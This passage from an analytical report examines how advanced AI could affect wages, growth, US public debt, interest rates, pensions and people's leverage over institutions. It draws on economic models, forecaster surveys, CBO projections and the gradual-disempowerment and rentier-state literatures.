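Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, show how much the speed of automation could matter for wages. In their model, faster automation raises wages up to a point, because it puts plentiful capital to use. Beyond that point, the tasks that only people can do disappear faster than capital builds up to make them valuable. Suppose capital could grow by 6 percent a year in a fully automated economy, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (*σ*) is 0.5. By their formulas,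 automation at 2 percent a year gives long-run wage growth of 4 percent, and automation at 3 percent gives 6 percent. At 5 percent, wage growth drops to 2 percent, and above 6 percent, wages stop growing and the labour share goes to zero. Planners therefore cannot predict wages from AI progress without also considering how quickly investment keeps up.

The most direct reply to Restrepo is *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025), which starts from the observation that reasoning is easier for machines than moving around and handling objects. If some essential physical work can never be automated, labour keeps a fixed share of income however much computing power there is. The same can happen if such work can be automated only with a very large amount of computing power, and computing power stops growing.

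These conditions are demanding, and Bara's own numerical example does not meet them. In its toy economy, physical work needs ten million times as much computing as mental work, and computing power grows by about 22 percent a year. Labour's share falls to one half after about 12 years, stays there for decades, and reaches zero after about 92 years. If computing power grew at the pace that Restrepo's figures imply for the years since 2007, the fall to zero would come after about 48 years, and better algorithms would bring it sooner still. The reply gives good reason to expect a long delay, which may be enough for some plans.

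### Tasks that hold growth back

Jones expects growth to accelerate eventually, but slowly, because tasks that resist automation act as weak links. He observes that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute.

Jones and Tonetti put a number on this. If AI became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of GDP, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

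*(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))*.

Software is about 2 percent of American GDP. With *σ* at 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by only 2 percent. If AI became infinitely good at all mental work, which they take to be a third of GDP, output would rise by less than a fifth at their preferred *σ* of 0.3, rise by half at 0.5, and more than triple at 0.75. Small changes in *σ*, which nobody has measured for AI, therefore change the estimate greatly.

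The calculation also assumes that the rest of the economy does not change. Free software would presumably spread to tasks that software does not do today, and Jones and Tonetti attribute most past growth to machines taking on new tasks. They use the formula as a first step toward a full simulation in which automation spreads. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. The early gains are modest in both cases because growth cannot explode until the last weak links are automated. If people always had to do 5 percent of tasks, output would eventually rise about 3.6-fold at *σ* = 0.3, and growth would then fall back to the rate at which people improve at those tasks.

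Critics mostly accept the logic but dispute the timing. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take such bottlenecks. In the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor notes that growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, but predicts at least 30 percent by then, expecting automation to come earlier. The disagreement is hard to settle because the timing depends on the tasks that are hardest to automate, where there is the least experience to draw on.

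Checking AI's work may be a persistent weak link. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the cost of producing work with AI is falling rapidly, while the cost of verifying it depends on human time and experience. They add that firms that automate entry-level jobs stop training the people who would later have checked AI's work. This is a plausible reason for growth to disappoint. But they also expect competition to push firms to use unverified AI output, in which case measured growth could be high while hidden errors accumulate.

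AI could have other effects quickly even if growth is slow. Jones points out that when every link matters, damage to one can do great harm. AI that was superhuman only at software might add little to GDP but still allow someone to hack the financial system.

### Automated research and faster growth

The strongest reason to expect faster growth is that AI could remove the limit on the number of researchers. In Restrepo's model, once computers can do all scientific work, research effort grows with computing power instead of population. If computing power grows at rate *g*, technology grows at *g/β* and output at *g*(1 + 1/*β*). If *β* is 2 and computing power grows by 20 percent a year, technology improves by 10 percent a year instead of half a percent, and output grows by 30 percent.

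That is extremely fast but steady, because Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given. In Jones and Tonetti's model, better technology makes the economy richer, a richer economy spends more on research and machines, and the extra research leads to more automation. If this loop is strong enough, each doubling of output takes less time than the one before. Doublings that took 20 years, then 10, then 5 and so on would all be over within 40 years, which is what economists mean by income becoming infinite in finite time. Physical limits would stop this acceleration long before then, but a plan that assumed 2 percent growth would already have failed.

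Research has weak links too. A drug still has to go through trials in people, and a new alloy still has to be made and tested. If these steps stay slow, automating the rest of a scientist's job has the same limited effect as free software.

### What economists and forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, surveyed opinion on these questions between October 2025 and February 2026. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts from 69 economists, 27 people working at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Only about 3 percent of the invited experts finished it, and only two of the economists came from the group the researchers had classed as well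 known. The researchers reweighted the economists' answers by experience and continent.

Each person surveyed gave probabilities for three levels of AI ability in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of all freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. On average, economists gave the slow scenario 39 percent, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13 percent and the public gave it 18 percent.

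The table shows the economists' median forecasts. The growth figure for 2050 is the average for 2045 to 2049. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| | Recent figure | 2050, overall forecast | 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Labour share of output | 55.5% | 50% | 45% |
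| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71% | 75% | 80% |

In the rapid scenario, Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs, roughly half of the fall in participation, to AI. The rest comes mainly from an ageing population. Respondents from AI companies and policy institutes expected larger changes in that scenario, with growth of 5.3 percent and a labour share of 40 percent. The economists' median 80 percent range for growth in the rapid scenario was wide, from 1 to 7 percent.

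Karger and colleagues also used the survey to test whether experts disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve or about what it will do to the economy. Disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI accounted for 16 percent of the spread in economists' growth forecasts for 2030, and disagreement about which level would arrive accounted for 0.3 percent. Nearly all the rest was each economist's own uncertainty.

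The direction of that result is probably right, but the method exaggerates it. The calculation compares the rapid scenario with the slow and moderate ones combined, so an economist who is sure of slow progress and one who is sure of moderate progress count as disagreeing about AI's effects. The scenarios also stop in 2030, so two economists who imagine very different AI in 2050 would appear to disagree only about economics. Karger and colleagues also warn that people may have pictured different things under the same label.

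### Sober forecasts or anchored ones

The economists gave sensible reasons for modest forecasts. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity noticeably. Populations are ageing, power stations and chip factories take years to build, and trade wars could offset some of the gains. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, adds that several economists doubted double-digit growth because no developed economy has ever sustained it. Even so, their forecast of 2.5 percent was higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with.

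The forecasts also show signs of anchoring. The survey displayed historical data prominently beside the questions, and Karger and colleagues accept that respondents may have relied on it too much. The forecasts for the rapid scenario are hard to reconcile with each other. They imply that by 2050 GDP more than doubles and total pay rises by almost 90 percent, while the median household's income rises by only 24 percent. Inequality and growth in the number of households could explain some of that gap. But household income growth of 0.8 percent a year looks a lot like the slow growth of recent decades, even though machines outperform people at most tasks in this scenario.

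The growth forecast itself depends on strong assumptions. It puts the economy 25 percent above the overall forecast in 2050. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, with *σ* at 0.3, AI would produce that gain if it became infinitely productive at tasks worth 40 percent of GDP. If it did so at tasks worth 90 percent, output would be 2.7 times as large. Slow adoption could explain the difference in 2030, but it is a weaker explanation by 2050.

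The 14 percent probability given to the rapid scenario is now more out of date than the economists' estimates of its effects. AI agents often finish day-long software tasks, which is already close to what the slow scenario describes for software in 2030, though robots are further behind. But if the economists are right about the effects of rapid progress, raising its probability hardly changes expected growth. Their median growth forecasts for 2025 to 2029 are 2.0 percent in the slow scenario, 2.6 percent in the middle one and 3.3 percent in the rapid one. Even with a 50 percent chance of the rapid scenario, the average would be about 2.8 percent.

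So 2.5 percent is a reasonable central figure for American growth, but the survey is weak evidence about how bad or good the extremes could be. A planner can cover more of the range by varying growth and the labour share together, as the last two cases below, which are invented, do.

| Case | Output in 2050 (2025 = 100) | Labour share in 2050 | Total pay in 2050 (2025 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists' overall forecast | 185 | 50% | 167 |
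| Economists' rapid scenario | 232 | 45% | 188 |
| Growth of 2.5% until 2035, then 10% | 535 | 15% | 145 |
| Growth of 2% throughout | 164 | 40% | 118 |

The worst case for workers is the one with the least growth. Economists call automation "so-so" when it replaces workers without making production much cheaper, and a plan that depends on wages is more vulnerable to this kind of automation than to explosive growth in output. In the third case, total pay still rises by 45 percent, but people who live on wages fall far behind owners of capital and can no longer afford things whose price follows total income, such as land in a popular city.

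## Checking assumptions about interest rates, public debt and pensions

Governments and pension schemes make promises based on forecasts of growth and pay. Faster growth often makes these promises easier to keep. But interest rates tend to rise with growth, and many schemes raise their money from wages, which may lag behind the rest of the economy.

### What the Congressional Budget Office holds fixed

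CBO projects that federal debt held by the public will rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 120 percent in 2036 and 175 percent in 2056. AI plays only a small part in these projections. CBO assumes it will add 0.1 percentage points to annual productivity growth over the coming decade. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) note in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that CBO has published no figure for AI's contribution in later years.

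Most of the other inputs follow past trends. CBO expects revenue to stay between 17 and 18 percent of GDP, close to its average over the past 50 years, which assumes that the tax base keeps roughly its present mix of wages and profits. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that labour force participation will fall from 62.5 to 61.9 percent by 2036, entirely because the population is changing. CBO's *The Demographic Outlook* (2026) projects that life expectancy at birth will rise from 79.0 years to 82.3 by 2056, assuming that death rates after 2028 fall at their average pace from 1950 to 2019. CBO notes that future medical advances may have different effects from past ones.

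CBO can count future retirees far more reliably than it can forecast earnings, because everyone who will turn 65 in 2056 is already 35. But its published tests of economic assumptions cover only modest changes. In CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* (2026), the worst of four adverse scenarios adds $379 billion to deficits that total $24.4 trillion over ten years, an increase of 1.6 percent. Ordinary political decisions could worsen the budget more than that scenario does. Brookings' *An update on the federal budget outlook* estimates that debt would reach 211 percent of GDP in 2056 if Congress made temporary tax cuts permanent and kept government services at their present level.

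### Why faster growth may not shrink the debt

The yearly change in the debt ratio is roughly

*Δd = (r − g)d + p*

where *d* is debt as a share of GDP, *r* is the average interest rate on it, *g* is the growth rate of GDP, and *p* is the primary deficit, meaning the deficit before interest payments. The interest and growth rates must either both include inflation or both exclude it.

CBO projects a primary deficit of 2.1 percent of GDP in 2036 and 2.2 percent in 2056. If it stays near that level in between, it accounts for about 43 of the 55 percentage points by which the debt-to-GDP ratio rises over those twenty years. The other 12 come from interest, because the average rate on the debt would by then exceed economic growth. Brookings expects the rate to overtake growth by 2031.

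Faster growth raises *g*, but it probably raises *r* as well. Economists usually start from the Ramsey rule, which goes back to the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

*r = ρ + θg*

Here *r* is the interest rate after inflation, *ρ* measures how impatient people are, *θ* measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer, and *g* is growth in consumption per person. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have little reason to save and some reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more.

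If *ρ* is 1 percent and *θ* is 1.5, growth of 2 percent implies a real interest rate of 4 percent, and growth of 10 percent implies 16 percent. The gap between interest and growth, *r − g*, widens from 2 percentage points to 6. A government whose debt equals GDP would then need a primary surplus of 6 percent of GDP to keep the ratio steady, instead of 2 percent. In general, the gap equals *ρ + (θ − 1)g*, so it widens with faster growth whenever *θ* is above 1.

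The rule is better at predicting the direction of interest rates than their exact level. At growth of 1.8 percent it gives a real rate of 3.7 percent, while CBO expects ten-year government bonds to pay 4.4 percent in the 2030s, or about 2.4 percent after inflation. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that this is partly because CBO thinks ageing and slower immigration will hold rates down. According to Dynan and colleagues, CBO also assumes that interest rates rise about one-for-one with productivity growth, which is equivalent to setting *θ* near 1, so the gap between interest rates and growth stays roughly the same. Faster growth still helps for a while because the government keeps paying the old rates on bonds it has already sold. Once those fall due, any further relief has to come from revenue growing faster than spending.

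Rates could also respond differently to AI than to ordinary growth. Dynan and colleagues point out that an AI boom might attract foreign capital, which would hold rates down. They estimate that debt would be 12 percentage points of GDP lower after thirty years if rates did not rise at all. Heavy investment would push rates up. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) estimates that data centres could need investment of 3.6 percent of GDP a year through 2032, with a growing share borrowed. That borrowing comes before the growth it is supposed to produce, so the government could face higher rates for years before it collects any extra tax.

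### How much growth would steady the debt

CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, based the 5 to 6 percent growth he considers necessary on a rough calculation at a conference in October 2026. Ma reports that Swagel assumed interest rates of 4 to 5 percent and put the growth needed before adjusting for inflation at 7 to 8 percent. With debt equal to GDP, interest at 4.5 percent and this year's primary deficit of 2.6 percent, the debt equation gives nearly the same result, 7.1 percent.

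That calculation keeps interest rates fixed, although Swagel also said that a strong economy tends to raise them. If rates rose by as much as growth did, no growth rate would be high enough to stabilise the debt unless the primary deficit shrank. Faster growth probably would shrink it, which may help explain why the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a university simulation of the federal budget, finds that growth of only 3.5 to 4 percent would be enough. Swagel expects CBO's forecasts in early 2027 to show stronger growth because of AI, though not enough to stabilise the debt.

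More public debt also makes borrowing more expensive. Swagel estimates that each extra percentage point in the debt-to-GDP ratio adds 0.015 percentage points to long-term interest rates, so a rise in debt from 101 to 175 percent of GDP would add about 1.1 points.

### Where the relief would come from

The table shows Dynan and colleagues' estimates of debt in 2056 if Congress leaves tax and spending rules unchanged and AI adds more to productivity growth than CBO assumes.

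| Extra productivity growth per year | Who receives the extra income | Debt, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| None (CBO's projection) | – | 175% |
| 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion to present income | 136% |
| 0.5 points | The richest fifth, as pay and capital income | 126% |
| 1 point | The richest fifth, as pay and capital income | 81% |
| 1 point | The richest fifth, as capital income only | 126% |

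Debt falls further when the rich get all the gains, because they pay a higher average tax rate. But if the gains go only to owners of capital, doubling the boost to productivity doesn't reduce debt any further. Dynan and colleagues assume that the government collects about 15 percent of this capital income, compared with 25.9 percent of the richest fifth's income overall. Their estimates leave out the cost of extra benefits for people who lose their jobs.

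In the first AI scenario, debt is 39 points lower than CBO projects. Lower spending relative to GDP accounts for 30 of those points, and higher revenue relative to GDP accounts for 2. The rest comes from the combined effect of growth and interest on existing debt. So the government would save mainly by letting spending on its programmes grow more slowly than the economy.

Faster wage growth would leave retirees on Social Security, the American state pension, further behind workers. The law ties a new retiree's pension to past wages but afterwards raises it only with prices. Suppose someone retires on 40 percent of the average wage. If wages grow by 1 percent a year after inflation, the pension is worth 33 percent of the average wage twenty years later. If they grow by 5 percent, it is worth 15 percent. Retirees might not accept this and could vote for larger pensions. Dynan and colleagues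 observe that Congress has kept revenue, and spending outside the largest benefit programmes, roughly stable relative to GDP for decades. They conclude that the projected improvement in public finances may be partly illusory. Tax cuts in 2001 and 2003, for example, helped to use up the surpluses that the boom of the late 1990s had produced.

*Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US*, by Ben Harris, Neil Mehrotra and William Overcash (Brookings, July 2026), simulates four scenarios over a shorter period, up to 2036: a broad rise in productivity, one that disrupts the labour market, one that mainly improves health, and all three combined. A once-in-a-generation rise in productivity would cut annual deficits from about 6 percent of GDP to 2 percent, but five side effects of AI could offset more than half of this gain.

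*AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say* (Bove, 2026) gives the paper's figures for most of these effects. Longer lives could add 3 million people of retirement age by 2036, and about 6 million fewer people could be working. Higher interest rates could add about $60 billion to the cost of the debt, and an AI arms race could add more than $350 billion to defence spending over the decade. The remaining effect is the shift of income from wages to capital, which is taxed more lightly.

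If $60 billion is the whole increase in interest costs, it looks low. CBO's projections imply debt of about $55 trillion in 2036. Even if faster growth cut that to $45 trillion, one extra percentage point of interest would cost $450 billion a year once the government had refinanced all of it. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner gives more weight to interest and health costs and concludes that faster productivity growth would leave the deficit at 7.9 percent of GDP after ten years instead of 7.2 percent.

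In most models, AI improves the federal budget somewhat. According to Third Way, a think tank, the Budget Lab at Yale estimates that AI could reduce deficits by 1.6 percent of GDP, or by 0.8 percent after allowing for effects on the labour market. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) reports that debt levels off in Yale's most optimistic scenario, which combines strong productivity growth with no mass unemployment. A planner can reasonably expect AI to help the budget, but should not rely on it to replace tax rises or spending cuts.

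### Pensions when wages lag

In a pay-as-you-go pension scheme, today's workers pay for today's retirees. The contribution rate that balances the scheme is

*τ = (b/w) × (R/N)*

where *b* is the average pension, *w* the average wage, *R* the number of retirees and *N* the number of workers. CBO projects that the United States will go from 2.7 people aged 25 to 64 for each person over 65 to 2.2 in 2056. If everyone in the younger group worked and the average pension were 40 percent of the average wage, the required rate would rise from 14.8 percent of wages to 18.2 percent. Brookings' *Demographics and the fiscal challenge* (2026) finds that ageing causes much of the projected rise in federal debt, and that neither more births nor more immigration would solve the problem quickly or completely.

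Falling wages could harm pension finances as much as ageing, and much faster. If wages dropped by 20 percent while existing pensions kept pace with prices, the required contribution rate would rise from 14.8 to 18.5 percent, even if the population did not change. Under American rules, new pensions would eventually fall with wages, but the scheme would lose revenue long before it saved much on benefits.

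Social Security has little financial room. AEI notes that, on CBO's projections, Social Security's retirement fund will run out of reserves in 2032. Spending on Social Security and Medicare, the health programme for older people, already exceeds payroll taxes and premiums by 2.7 percent of GDP, and the gap is projected to average 5.2 percent between 2047 and 2056. Congress could pay for pensions from other taxes, and it might have a reason to do so if AI threatens jobs. Dynan and colleagues discuss abolishing payroll taxes to protect jobs, since that would cut the cost of employing people by roughly 15 percent. Pensions would then need a new source of money.

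A smaller workforce may matter less for output than for pension funding and care. On CBO's figures, people aged 25 to 64 fall from 73 to 69 percent of all adults over 25. If each of them produces as much as before, output per adult will be about 6 percent lower than if their share had not changed. Extra productivity growth of 0.2 percentage points a year would make up for that over thirty years, and AI could plausibly provide it. The country would then produce enough to support its retirees, but a pension scheme funded from wages might still be unable to pay them. Ageing also increases the need for care, which involves lifting, washing and company. If machines remain poor at this work, care workers will stay scarce even if there is no shortage of office workers.

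Longer lives would make pensions cost more. CBO expects someone who reaches 65 in 2056 to live another 21.9 years on average. If medical advances raised that to 30 years, a pension fund that earns 2 percent a year after inflation would need about $448,000 instead of $353,000 to pay someone $20,000 a year from age 65, an increase of 27 percent. At a return of 8 percent, the cost would rise from $204,000 to $225,000, or 10 percent. A fund that tests longer lives and higher returns separately will miss how much the higher returns offset the cost of longer lives.

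The offset is uncertain because longer lives may themselves reduce returns. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) models AI as an increase in the demand for capital, which raises returns, and longer life as an increase in saving for retirement, which lowers them. The model treats these as separate shocks. If AI caused both, they could happen together, and their effects on returns could partly cancel out. A medical breakthrough without much growth is the combination to worry about, because a fund would have to pay pensions for longer while earning lower returns.

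### Discounting benefits that arrive late

Interest rates also determine how much a distant payment is worth now. One million dollars due in 30 years is worth about $308,000 today at 4 percent and $11,600 at 16 percent. If rates jumped from 4 to 16 percent, a new 30-year bond that pays everything at the end would lose 96 percent of its market value.

A pension fund that held this bond to meet a fixed promise could still pay in full, because the bond would pay out the million dollars on time. But if wages and living standards had grown by 10 percent a year, the pension would buy very little of what other people then took for granted. Trustees therefore need to decide whether they are promising a sum of money or a standard of living.

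High rates can also mislead planners about whom to help. The Ramsey rule gives a high rate because it assumes that people in the future will be rich, so an extra dollar will matter little to them. If a fund serves people whose incomes do not grow, the growth term is zero, and at the remaining 1 percent the million dollars is worth $742,000 today. Market returns still determine how much the fund must save. If investments earn 16 percent after inflation, $11,600 saved today is enough. The sensible response is to invest now and pay out later, without concluding that these people's needs hardly count.

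### Do bond markets expect transformative AI?

Since growth should raise interest rates, bond prices might show whether investors expect transformative AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real rates would rise whether investors expected AI to go well or badly. Investors who expected it to make everyone rich would save less because, as in the Ramsey rule, extra money would be worth less to them once they were richer, and those who expected it to kill everyone would have little reason to save. Yet 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low when Chow and colleagues first made this argument. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong.

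The test is much better at detecting that investors are nearly certain of explosive growth than that they consider it a serious possibility. A bond's price reflects the average of what its payment would be worth in each possible future, and the payment is worth most in futures where people are still fairly poor. Suppose investors who were certain that growth would stay at 2 percent now see a 20 percent chance that it will be 10 percent from now on. The price of a bond that pays a million dollars in 30 years falls from $308,000 to $249,000, so its yield rises from 4 percent to only 4.7 percent. A 50 percent chance would raise the yield to only 6.3 percent. A 20 percent chance of human extinction before the bond pays has almost the same effect as a 20 percent chance of explosive growth.

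Another objection, which Chow and colleagues recognise, is that uncertainty about future income makes people save more, which lowers rates. Workers who fear for their jobs might also save more. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. Some could encourage saving. For example, people who expected AI to produce a costly treatment for ageing might want more money in twenty years, however rich they were by then. And a trader who thinks the market is wrong about 2050 may have to wait many years to profit from that view.

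*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, updated July 2026) examines how bond yields moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. Long-term yields fell around these dates, although on the simplest reading of Chow and colleagues' argument they should have risen. They fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which users of Metaculus, a forecasting site, expected general AI to arrive sooner.

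In a standard model, the average fall means that investors cut either their forecast of annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or limitless abundance, by 0.098 points. The growth explanation is hard to believe if the effects last, because thirty such cuts would take about 1.5 points off expected growth, and CBO expects growth of only 1.8 percent. Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations. One is that AI may shift wealth towards rich households that save much of their income, and their demand for safe bonds would push yields down even if investors expected faster growth.

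Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that good news about AI makes government debt safer because growth would raise revenue much more than spending. Dynan and colleagues agree about the direction of the effect on the budget, and both findings depend on Congress not giving away the extra revenue. The size of the effect is doubtful. Kung and Paron calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth would lower yields by about 0.7 percentage points if markets fully priced it in, roughly ten times the fall they report in the three days around a release. They also give two different figures, 1.07 and 1.53, for how strongly revenue responds to growth.

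The result also depends on which AI releases are studied. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) includes models that anyone can download and modify, and finds that yields rise around their releases but fall around those of other models. The combined effect of all AI releases may therefore be small.

By October 2026 long-term yields had reached their highest level in 24 years, but Ma lists several causes besides AI, including oil prices, expected rate rises by the Federal Reserve and the size of the public debt. Pension trustees therefore cannot tell from yields how likely investors think transformative AI is. They can still use yields to see what return they could lock in now, and they can test their plan against interest rates well above and below current ones.

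## Checking assumptions about governments, firms and other institutions

A pension or a government bond is only as safe as the institution that has to pay it. Most plans assume that governments, courts and companies will go on serving people about as well as they do now. These institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. If AI could fill most of these roles, institutions would have less reason to treat people well.

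### How people could lose influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose most of their influence over society without any AI system rebelling or any group seizing power. In their account, people control institutions explicitly, as when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and also implicitly. An institution that depends on people's work has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative, whether or not anyone in charge cares about them. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit control is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

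Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP, so firms mostly produce what people want. People can pay mainly because they earn wages. If AI does the work, labour's share of income falls and firms look for other customers. A company that insists on human decisions falls behind rivals that let AI make them faster. The change can also reinforce itself, because firms and students won't invest in skills they expect AI to take over. In the milder outcome, people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until even necessities are hard to afford.

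Governments depend on people's taxes and on their willingness to obey most laws without force. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence made states more responsive to their citizens. For example, suppose a year of schooling costs the government $15,000 and raises a pupil's lifetime earnings by $75,000 in today's money. If the government collects a quarter of that in tax, it gets back $18,750, which is more than it spent. If AI cuts the gain in earnings to $20,000, the government gets back only $5,000. The finance ministry then has a reason to close the school, even if voters still want it.

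Rulers also depend on police and soldiers, who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Autonomous weapons might carry out that order, and AI surveillance could help officials stop a protest before it starts. If AI also drafts and interprets the law, citizens may need AI to find out what the law requires of them. Elections could continue while their results mattered less and less.

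Kulveit and colleagues describe culture in evolutionary terms. Ideas and customs compete to spread, and until now they have needed people to spread them. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI that writes, passes on and responds to ideas would weaken that limit. Their early example is "Sydney", an erratic personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and unrelated models can now imitate it after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, so the example shows only that a cultural pattern can spread through training data.

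### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between governments, markets and public opinion can do damage, even though they might be expected to keep each system in check. Governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, but tobacco companies also spent decades using their profits to influence both laws and public attitudes.

Attempts to repair one system can also strain another. Suppose AI profits replace most wages, and the government taxes those profits to pay every adult an income. People can then afford to live, but they rely on the state for money while the state no longer needs their taxes. Protesters could lose their income, and people without jobs cannot strike. Similarly, regulating AI-made media would give officials more say over what people read. Giving voters more power would leave the state more exposed to AI's influence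 on public opinion.

This argument is more convincing as a warning than as a prediction. Competition pushes firms to replace people only where the law allows it, and a firm loses little by obeying a law that binds every firm in its market. Rich countries banned child labour even though it was cheap. Competition between countries is harder to control, but inefficient countries rarely disappear as quickly as inefficient firms, so their citizens have more time to react.

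The argument also requires AI to keep improving until hardly anyone is needed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, says they share an assumption of uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while power stations and hospitals still needed staff, the remaining workers could have more leverage than before, for the same reason that bottleneck tasks pay high wages.

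The careers charity 80,000 Hours is very uncertain how likely these outcomes are. Its article *Gradual disempowerment* mentions that advanced AI might help people solve the problem, but they would have to notice it in time, and the article explains why they might not. The first organisations to hand decisions to AI do well, so others copy them. By the time a company's board wants to overrule its AI, any attempt to do so may lower the share price.

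### Evidence from oil states

Some governments live largely on outside income, usually from oil, and collect little tax from their people. Political scientists call these countries *rentier states*. Kulveit and colleagues use them to illustrate how a state can become less responsive to its citizens when it needs them less. Researchers disagree about whether oil has this effect.

Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after accounting for income, and the pattern extended beyond the Middle East. Ross found some support for two explanations that are relevant to AI. One is that governments with oil money can tax lightly and spend freely, which weakens demands for representation. The other is that they can afford larger security forces.

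Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Oil producers may differ from other countries in ways that have nothing to do with oil, so Haber and Menaldo followed each country over time, in some cases from 1800. They found that countries did not become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and some of their tests suggested that they became more democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that foreign companies had kept much of the profit until the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil. In their analysis, oil made transitions to democracy less likely only after that.

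If Andersen and Ross are right, the political effect of AI profits will depend on who controls them. A government that owns the data centres would resemble an oil state more closely than one that has to tax private companies. But in the second case, the companies would have leverage over the government, which may not help ordinary citizens.

Oil money can even support democracy. Thad Dunning argued in *Crude Democracy* (2008) that the rich have less to fear from elections when a government can pay for public services without taxing them heavily. Norway was already a democracy when it found its large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one. Much of the evidence that oil does harm is about dictatorships lasting longer than they otherwise might have, which is less worrying for countries where elections already work.

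The Gulf states only partly fit the theory. Qatar's government could fund itself without its citizens' labour, yet it gives them free schooling and health care. Foreigners do most of the work there and have far fewer rights. The government evidently does not treat people according to how much it needs their work. But Qatari citizens have little power to change the government, so these benefits depend on its continued goodwill.

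Oil revenue also removes only a ruler's need for taxpayers. The ruler still needs people to serve as soldiers, police and officials, and AI might replace them too. A planner in an established democracy can therefore treat falling wage taxes as a moderate threat to political rights, but has more reason to worry if the army and police come to need few people.

### Rights without bargaining power

Children and pensioners seem to be a simple counterexample to the claim that people need economic leverage to keep their rights. Neither group does much paid work, yet rich countries protect both and spend heavily on them.

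The usual explanation for why institutions look after children and pensioners is that workers and voters support them. Parents defend their children's interests, workers expect to grow old themselves, and pensioners vote in large numbers. None of this would protect people if the whole population lost its leverage at once, because nobody with leverage would remain to defend the rest.

Foreign aid gives a rough idea of how much governments will give out of goodwill to people who cannot vote in their elections or go on strike against them. Rich countries typically spend about 8 percent of GDP on pensions and around 0.3 percent of national income on aid to poorer countries. The comparison is unfair in some ways, since pensioners paid contributions and voters care more about their neighbours. But even the smaller share could buy a lot in a much richer world. If output grew tenfold, 0.3 percent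 of it would equal 3 percent of today's output.

Being needed does not guarantee rights either. Enslaved people in the American South were essential to its economy but had almost no rights, because their owners could force them to work. Economic leverage protects people who are free to withhold their labour, and that freedom depends on law and organisation as well as on labour being scarce. The reply to the pensioner objection is therefore sound but incomplete. Votes, courts and habits of decency also protect people, and nobody has measured how well they would do so without economic leverage.

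### How well institutions serve people now

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies and governments are "fairly aligned" with what people want. Critics say this is too generous. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion with 1,779 policy changes proposed in the United States between 1981 and 2002. After accounting for the views of the rich and of interest groups, they found that the views of average citizens had almost no separate effect on what the government did.

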